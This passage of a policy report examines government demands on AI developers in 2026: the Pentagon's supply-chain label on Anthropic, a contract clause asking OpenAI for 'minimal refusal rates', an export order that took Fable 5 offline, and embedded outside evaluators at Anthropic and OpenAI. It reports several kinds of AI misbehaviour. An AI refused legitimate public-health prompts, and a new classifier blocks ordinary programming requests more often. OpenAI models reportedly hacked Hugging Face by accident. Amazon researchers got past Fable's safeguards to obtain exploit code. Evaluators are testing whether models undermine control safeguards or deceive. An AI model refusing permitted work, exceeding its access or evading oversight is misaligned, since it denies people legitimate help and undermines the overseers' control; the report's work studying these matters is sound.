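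Michael has since given another reason for changing suppliers. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes him as saying that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever happened with Anthropic. This is a good argument for buying from several companies, but it does not explain why the department had to exclude Anthropic.

### Two labels and two courts

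Hegseth issued the label under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Congress requires challenges under the second to go directly to an appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to fight two cases, with opposite results.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
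| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
| Early ruling | Suspended the label, 26 March 2026 | Declined to suspend it, 8 April 2026 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that an open disagreement over contract terms was not sabotage. She wrote that the department could choose another supplier but could not impose these penalties. Michael called her first ruling, in March, "a disgrace" with dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

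Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the appeals court's reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the broader statute requires no bad motive. He found the risk real even if Anthropic meant well, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the department cannot keep using old versions forever. He had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute but disagreed with her about the department's motive. In his view, the department excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because of its speech.

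Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive acts, not "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions on a product. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning matters for any supplier with a human rights policy because, under the majority's ruling, a company that openly refuses a contract term on principle can lawfully lose much more than the contract.

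On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request. At the start of December, the second label remains in force for the department's systems and the contractors who work on them. The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

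Michael said in September that the department had switched about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Other parts of the government stayed interested in Anthropic. In April, White House officials were discussing how to collaborate on its Mythos model, which an export order led the company to disable two months later.

### What the Pentagon asked of OpenAI

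OpenAI, Google and xAI signed agreements with the Pentagon in July 2025 on much the same terms as Anthropic. The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. It is also suing OpenAI over copyright, but the records came from the government.

One of them, a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003, calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". The refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports what each side said about the clause.

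OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be a draft the department had proposed. His statement supports the claim that the department asked for the clause.

What OpenAI agreed to is disputed. A separate page, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, shows OpenAI accepting an expanded version P00003. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that answer. Evans said OpenAI had rejected the wording, the department had removed it, and the signed contract did not contain it. The department also says the document was a draft.

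OpenAI's explanation is plausible because the signature page may belong to a later text with the same number. The company could settle the matter by publishing the corresponding passage of the signed contract.

No public evidence shows how often OpenAI's model for the department refuses requests. By September the department had government-tuned models on GenAI.mil, and Vincent spoke to officials who used them, but nobody has published a comparison with the public versions. The contract would not show this either, because OpenAI could have rejected the clause and still supplied a model that rarely refuses.

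A low refusal rate can be harmless. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that commercial Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Military analysts likewise need answers about weapons and poisons that a company might not give to the public. The worry is that "minimal" does not distinguish needless refusals from those that protect people, such as refusing to compile files on peaceful protesters.

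On 27 February, the day Trump and Hegseth moved against Anthropic, OpenAI reportedly finalised a deal to put its models on classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". Under an amended contract of the same date, OpenAI's engineers will work inside the military, including at combatant commands, to help staff use the system.

OpenAI says the agreement forbids mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two closely resemble the limits that the department refused to accept from Anthropic. The department may have accepted OpenAI's terms because they prohibit only what the law already prohibits, which would make them compatible with "all lawful uses". Outsiders cannot check this because the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards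 were "safety theater", but his company had just lost the business to OpenAI.

The documents on Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but this proves little because The Intercept is still waiting for the two companies' contracts for classified networks. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports that the Pentagon announced such deals with eight companies in May for "lawful operational use".

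### Why procedures for legal orders miss a contract condition

GNI's questions about legal basis and narrow interpretation are designed for cases in which a government demands something and a company decides whether to obey. A government that is a customer needs no legal basis to say what it wants to buy. Its request therefore goes to the sales and engineering teams, and the lawyers who handle police warrants may never see it.

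The department's agreements make this problem worse. All four provide for regular briefings between the companies and the military, and for the "iterative refinement" of models to suit military needs. If an officer at one of these meetings asks an engineer to make a model refuse fewer requests, the engineer can treat this as ordinary customer feedback. The company would be carrying out its contract, so nobody would record the request as a government demand.

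The company may also want to say yes, because a military contract brings money, prestige and influence over how the government uses AI, and a rival may be ready to sign within hours. A company gains little by interpreting a police warrant generously, since complying with one brings in no revenue.

Notifying users does not work either, because the users here are soldiers and officials who know whose software they are using. The people at risk are those the military watches or attacks using the model. They have no account with the company, so it could not notify them even if secrecy law allowed it. They are also outside GNI's principles, which protect people who use communications services.

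Wider public oversight is also weak. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Congress and the public often cannot tell how well the military's use of AI complies with the laws of war and other limits.

### What an assessor would need to see

An assessor should start with the contract drafts and a record of who proposed and who rejected each change. In OpenAI's case, an assessor could probably tell within a day who was right about "minimal refusal rates" by comparing the department's draft, OpenAI's reply and the signed version. Anthropic's emails provided a record of this kind. Without them, the public would have had two angry accounts of the negotiation and no way to choose between them.

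The drafts would also show which clauses a company accepted without argument. A lawsuit would not reveal them, because neither side has a reason to sue over them.

Next, the assessor would need to compare the model supplied to the government with the public one. Suppose a technical expert gives both models the same 1,000 requests, and the public model refuses 120 while the government's refuses 15. The totals alone don't show whether the difference is a problem, so the expert would need to sort the 105 additional answers by subject. If they are about treating chemical injuries, the change is probably an improvement, but the assessor would have reason to question the company if some are about tracking journalists.

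The test has to cover the whole product, because Claude Gov differs from commercial Claude partly in its monitoring, and comparing only the two models' answers would miss that difference. According to Anthropic's evidence, a deployed model never changes, and the company must train a new model to replace it. An assessor could therefore test each version at the company before delivery, without entering a classified system. Those tests would not reveal instructions or filters that the department, or OpenAI's engineers working with it, added later.

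The department's feedback may be a simpler source. The department tests Anthropic's models itself and sends the company comments and requests. A file of those requests and the company's replies would be close to a log of modification demands.

The assessor should find out who approved the differences between the two versions. A sales manager who could lose the contract should not be the only person to approve fewer refusals. The file should include the name of someone responsible for safety or human rights, what that person tested, and any objections. The assessor should also ask whether the company has any way of learning that the customer has broken a limit. Anthropic had none, so the assessor could confirm that the company had defended its two limits in the negotiation but not that the limits had protected anybody.

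An assessor could not read the classified parts of this material without the government's consent, as with secret surveillance orders. But the government also redacted parts of the contract papers to protect corporate secrets. A company could show those passages to an assessor under a confidentiality agreement if they contained nothing classified.

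## Government orders on who may use a model

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use Claude. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further, ordering the company to keep other people from using its newest models. Over the next six months the US government also asked developers to limit early releases and, reportedly, to pause a line of research. As far as outsiders know, only the June demand was a formal legal order.

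| Demand in 2026 | Legal basis | Form | What was public | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June: no foreign access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence | Export control law | Letter | Anthropic announced it; the press published the text | Anthropic shut both models off for everyone |
| June: a limited first release of GPT-5.6 | None stated | Request | OpenAI announced it | OpenAI agreed |
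| July: approval of who gets early access | Probably a voluntary scheme under an executive order | Informal | Press reports from unnamed sources | Reportedly submitted its partner list |
| August: safety measures | Not known | Not known | That the White House and companies were working on them | Not known |
| December: a pause in cryptography research | None reported | Reportedly a request | Press reports from unnamed sources | Not known |

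### The export order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable, the public version, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to the partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about the finding, according to Fortune (2026). Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

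Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials first spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", but gave no further details. Anthropic left them up. At 5.21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

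In his letter, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, gave no reason and applied the requirement "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans' access to both models too. Its other models stayed available.

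The government did not publish the letter. Anthropic announced it the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and Bloomberg published the text four days later. Users therefore quickly learned why they had lost access to the model, which is unusual for a national security demand.

### Whether using a model is an export

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

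The department had already used private letters like this to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used one to control access to an AI model. Someone who uses Fable over the internet never obtains its weights, and in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. When a company in the US gives a foreigner the machine-readable version of a program, the rules do not count it as an export, even though an engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), however, considers the legal framework at least plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, because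 some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled information about cyber weapons.

A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Nearly 150 security leaders also asked the government to reverse it, in a letter organised by Alex Stamos, who had resigned as Yahoo's head of security over the email scanner. They feared the order would discourage American companies from building tools that find and fix software flaws, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

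Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published. They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and who could lift the order. An assessor would want answers to the same questions.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He said that the government had relied on its own evaluation of the risk and that "it wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

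### How Anthropic got the models back

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after an absence of almost three weeks.

By then Anthropic had changed the product. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it worked closely with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. An assessor who looked only at the two letters would miss that a demand about access ended in a change to the product.

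Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. These may be good ideas, and some continued existing work. But the company made the promises while negotiating for the return of its leading product, so an assessor should ask which of them officials had requested.

Stricter safeguards can also reduce privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and police can ask for any data it keeps.

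### Was the June order necessary?

Under the test GNI uses, the government would have to show that there was a specific threat, that the threat was directly connected to access to the models, and that no milder measure would have worked.

The government had some evidence of a threat. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, described the result as making a cyber weapon operable. According to Tom's Hardware, a Chinese group had also reportedly gained access to the model.

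Anthropic answered that attackers could get the same help from other models. It gave the exploit task to eight of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable prevented very little. But the company ran these tests itself, and they covered only what Amazon had reported. Because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, officials could reasonably have feared that the technique would unlock more than that.

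There is also a case for the government acting before the technical argument was settled. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls a fast, sweeping suspension the conservative choice because it can stop a possible leak in the meantime. The suspension did real but limited harm to users, who could still use Anthropic's older models and those of other companies.

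Even so, the order was much broader than the problem required. It excluded Canadians and Germans under a rule about military intelligence in listed countries. It also covered Mythos, which Anthropic already restricted to selected partners, and shut out foreign engineers the company might have needed to fix the flaw. Two weeks later the government exempted many of these people, so it could evidently have written a narrower order. The R Street Institute, a think tank, points out that the order was also easy to evade, because an American could ask Fable a question and forward the answer abroad.

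The order on Fable, as written, fails the test because it named no threat, had no end date, and applied to nearly everyone outside the United States. A suspension of a few days, with a stated reason and a date for review, could probably have passed.

That does not settle whether Anthropic was right to refuse the earlier request. Sacks says the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused to do either. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Both accounts may be true. An assessor could read the call notes to establish whether the company knew, before the 90 minutes ran out, which flaw it was supposed to fix. If it did, and its own security staff thought the flaw was dangerous, refusing was a mistake, however badly the government later drafted its order.

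Anthropic's response to the letter is easier to judge. The company obeyed, told the public, disputed the evidence and negotiated. It is less clear whether it had to cut off everybody. Some American organisations could perhaps have vouched for the nationality of their staff, but the order took effect immediately and carried criminal penalties, so Anthropic had good reason to be cautious.

### Choosing who gets early access

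On the day Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos, OpenAI announced that its next models would go first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did this at the government's request and called it a "short-term step". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.6.

The arrangement soon looked more permanent. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a July CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that Glasswing and Daybreak, a similar programme at OpenAI, now needed government approval for their partner lists. The White House ran the approvals through a programme called Gold Eagle and described participation as voluntary.

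An executive order of 2 June probably provides the framework. It told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. When Kessler was asked what would happen if the next developer declined, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". After what had happened to Anthropic, a developer would have been unwise to treat the scheme as optional.

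An order can be challenged in court, but if officials quietly remove a customer from a list, the developer will know and the customer may never learn that officials were responsible. An assessor could compare the list that Anthropic or OpenAI proposed with the one the government approved, and ask what reason officials gave for each removal. A pattern, such as the removal of every newspaper or every organisation from one country, would be worth raising with the company even if each removal looked sensible alone.

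By August, the administration's cooperation with companies included undisclosed safety measures, and lawmakers were criticising its AI strategy as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). The government had reason to worry, because in July OpenAI models had inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But secret measures can also include limits on what users may ask or requirements to report users, and nobody outside could check whether these did.

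### Testing a model and controlling its release

Governments had for some time tested models before release without deciding who could use them. Before Anthropic launched Fable, US and British government testers helped look for weaknesses in its safeguards. In this kind of testing, officials try to make the model do something dangerous and report what they find. The developer then decides whether to fix the problem, delay the release or go ahead.

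Testing poses little danger to users' rights, because testers need access to the model, not to anyone's conversations. It can also protect people from misuse of the model. Government control over release carries a larger risk, because officials can use it to reward friendly companies and punish others. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he celebrated when the company lost Fable.

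In practice, advisory testing and government approval have started to merge, because a developer that needs approval can hardly treat test results as advice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined Fable's old and new safeguards during the June negotiations. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both extremely strong. Lutnick then wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

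An assessor should look for a case in which the developer and the testers disagreed, to tell whether the developer agreed only to testing or also let the government block a release. If the company released the model anyway and suffered no penalty, the government was only testing. If no such case exists, the assessor could ask staff what they believed would happen if the company released a model despite the testers' objections.

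Anthropic wants the government to have some control. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued days before the June order that the government should be able to block a model that poses unacceptable risks, based on outside assessments and with protection against political favouritism. In June the company complained that the government had used such a power without a proper process.

### The request to pause cryptography research

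In early December *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. Faisal (2026) notes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. Nobody has reported a written order or a legal basis.

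VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports that the administration asked developers to pause because officials feared China might steal the work, though he could not establish whether all of them did. He says the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" before release, and compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, the government has made more access demands than the public knows about. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that on 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a requested pause and said it was not slowing AI.

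In a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They also confirmed that they had told the government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks.

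The statement does not mention a request from the NSA or a pause, so it neither confirms nor denies the newspaper's report. Some of its wording suggests that research continued. The companies say in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic abilities, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. But they could have kept testing with a much smaller team, which is what the NSA reportedly wanted, and Yahoo's 2016 denial was also in the present tense.

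One report suggests that OpenAI did cut back. According to Faisal, The Information reported that in mid-November Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, barred his staff from applying its AI to mathematics that might undermine encryption. He may have been responding to the NSA, or he may have reached the same conclusion without being asked. An assessor with access to his instruction and any message from the agency could probably tell which by comparing their dates.

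The assessor should also read the drafts of the joint statement. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the companies and the administration as issuing coordinated statements that day. Coordination was sensible when rumours were unsettling the markets, but it also gave officials a chance to ask the companies to leave things out.

### When a company should comply

GNI's procedures make it harder for a government to get what it asks for. They work well when police want a journalist's emails, but less well for the cryptography request, because the weaknesses might help someone read private messages worldwide. A leak of the method would expose dissidents as well as banks. A developer that restricted the research might protect its users' privacy better than one that refused the request on principle.

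Companies, as well as governments, say the wider danger is real. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

Still, a company should not take the NSA's reasons on trust. The agency protects American systems but also breaks codes, so it could benefit from a weakness that few others know about. A pause would also leave the weaknesses open to anyone else who found them. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that the weaknesses exist, withheld the methods and urged everyone to move to newer encryption. That seems a good response whether or not the NSA asked for a pause, because it gives defenders time to switch without showing attackers how to exploit the weaknesses.

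An assessor therefore cannot just count refusals. A company deserves credit for taking a model down within the hour if its own engineers have confirmed a serious flaw, but it has been careless if it does so because an official sounded worried, even if the official later turns out to be right. To tell these cases apart, the assessor needs a record of what the company knew when it decided, any technical tests it ran, and any milder measure it proposed. In an emergency the company may not have time to write much down, but it can complete the record the following week and ask the government to put its reasons in writing.

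## Outside assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An assessor would have to read and understand internal messages and test results to find out what Anthropic knew when it refused to withdraw Fable. A few outsiders now have something close to that access, because Anthropic and OpenAI began letting people from outside testing groups work inside the companies in the second half of 2026. They study how the models behave and what risks they pose, so they would come across a government's demand only by accident. But they see far more of a developer's systems than a Global Network Initiative (GNI) assessor normally would.

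### METR at Anthropic

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on every frontier AI developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to start without waiting for the others (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks.

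Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, had begun receiving this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. Anthropic's reasoning is close to GNI's. The company says it cannot publish all the evidence behind its safety decisions because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it shows the evidence to outsiders and lets them publish conclusions.

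METR does not charge for this. It is funded by donations, declines donations from employees of frontier AI developers, and has never accepted funding from an AI company, though it uses large amounts of free model access. In the six months to August, it raised about $71 million in commitments. METR is more financially independent than the accountants and law firms that GNI's member companies hire.

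METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates how much AI has sped up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work involved the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, and drew on about fifteen interviews and on internal data about test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Most of that period fell before the October announcement.

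*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. For this assessment, however, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A GNI assessor also records what a company withheld, but only in the confidential report.

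METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions. Anthropic said in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

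The difference is small, but someone making the same comparison at Yahoo in 2006 would have found the police notice that contradicted the Yahoo lawyer's testimony to Congress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also openly disagrees with Anthropic on one point. METR accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

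### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access on 12 September. The programme that followed is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors, each with its own subject:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine the safeguards meant to control them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
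- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, is helping OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited written reasoning, selected internal tests and many transcripts. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also approves the individual staff. It provides the workspace and pays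 for computing, but does not pay Transluce. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised.

Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce may not publish any result about a model that OpenAI uses only internally. It can say publicly if these limits affected its conclusions, and it will give the complete version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

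*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further restriction that Apollo has accepted. Apollo cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it would be a serious handicap in a case like Dragonfly, where executives reportedly avoided taking notes and an employee's word might have been the only evidence.

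Transluce's six-week pilot runs into January 2027, and Apollo's four-month pilot runs into about March. The terms of both pilots are public, but their reports are not yet available.

### Whether state demands are in scope

The assessments announced so far cover subjects other than how the companies respond to governments. OpenAI says its initial ones focus on alignment and safeguards for models "during training and internal use". A special version for the Pentagon would fall outside that focus once OpenAI had delivered it. Transluce's announcement does not mention governments. METR's published work at Anthropic is about the pace of research and the risks that follow from it.

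Amodei's pledge is broader. If evaluators verify Anthropic's "commitments", they could reasonably ask whether the company kept its two limits on military use of Claude, or what it promised officials to get Fable back. But somebody would have to decide that these count as safety commitments, and METR may prefer to assign its six people to other work. METR describes its purpose as finding out whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, which is a different problem from a government having too much control over a model.

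An assessor could still discover a modification demand by accident. For the first stage of its work, Apollo is to receive relevant training data, selected versions of models saved during training, and records of OpenAI's interventions in training. If OpenAI had taught one of those models to refuse fewer military requests, Apollo might well see the change. But it might not see who had asked for the change, and it would have no particular reason to find out. METR is studying a single training run, so it could miss a government version that OpenAI trained separately.

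The standards that evaluators have proposed for themselves may not close this gap. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, calls for evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, except to customers' sensitive data. The exception is sensible for customers such as hospitals and banks, but the Pentagon is also a customer, and a company could cite the exception to withhold the Pentagon's requests.

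The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of hiring software. The law was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### The terms compared with GNI's

| | GNI assessment | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
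|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The company, from GNI's list; other members can object | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays | The company | METR's donors; Anthropic gives free model use | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing |
| What the assessor sees | Policies, case files and staff interviews | Internal tools, data and staff | Selected models, tests and training records |
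| How long | One review every two to three years | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Main question | Is the company trying in good faith to protect expression and privacy? | How risky are the models, and does the company keep its safety commitments? | Do the models misbehave, and would OpenAI notice? |
| Who judges the result | GNI's board, including civil society, academics and investors | METR | Each assessor |
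| What the public gets | A verdict and a summary | METR's report | The assessors' reports |
| What the company can remove | Any non-public information | In the November report, any non-public information | Confidential information; it can also ask for a delay |
| Government demands | A main subject | Not the subject of the published reports | Not among the announced subjects |

The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI have technical access, while GNI has a human rights standard and outside members who judge the result. If a government persuaded OpenAI to change how its model discusses an election, a GNI assessor could read the correspondence and ask whether OpenAI had demanded a legal basis, but might have to rely on the engineers' account of what they changed. Apollo's researchers could compare the model before and after, but a test for deception would not give them a basis for deciding whether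 OpenAI should have refused.

Even on AI risk, their own subject, the evaluators have fewer standards to measure against than an accountant does. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standard claims about risk that an outsider could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She therefore wants the evidence itself made public. GNI's three-part test is vague in places, but an assessor can at least use it to decide which questions to ask about a censorship order.

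### How independent the assessors are

Gyges thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts people from AI companies. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The last point is the most serious, but it also applies to GNI, which a company can leave at any time.

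Access can also influence an assessor who takes no money. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report to be invited back, and that it does not cover pending job offers or recent employment. GNI's twelve-month ban on taking a job with the assessed company addresses part of this, and OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods.

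Donations from developers' employees could also affect an assessor's independence. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted gifts. Goodfire's independence is harder to establish. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and he thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

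In an assessment of how companies respond to state demands, the assessor's ties to governments would matter as much as its ties to companies. METR's donors include the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Neither is improper, and both are useful for research on AI risk. But METR would have a conflict of interest if it had to judge whether Anthropic had given in too easily to the British government or the EU. Existing conflict-of-interest rules focus on the company being assessed, so they might not cover ties to governments.

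### Classified work and security clearance

Employee-like access does not include classified material, because most employees cannot see it either. Executive Order 13526, which governs US classified information, limits access to people who have been found eligible by the government (usually called having a clearance), have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and need to know the particular information to carry out or assist a government function.

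The need-to-know requirement is the main obstacle. Concern for human rights would not legally entitle a METR researcher with a Top Secret clearance to read Anthropic's classified papers. An agency would have to decide that the assessment served a government purpose, and that agency might be the one that had made the demand of Anthropic.

Getting the clearance is also slow. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months. An agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the applicant, who must normally be a US citizen, so an international team would lose some of its members. The assessor would need approved rooms and computers for reading documents and keeping notes. People with access to the most sensitive programmes must let the government review anything they write about those programmes before publishing it. The government could also withdraw the clearance.

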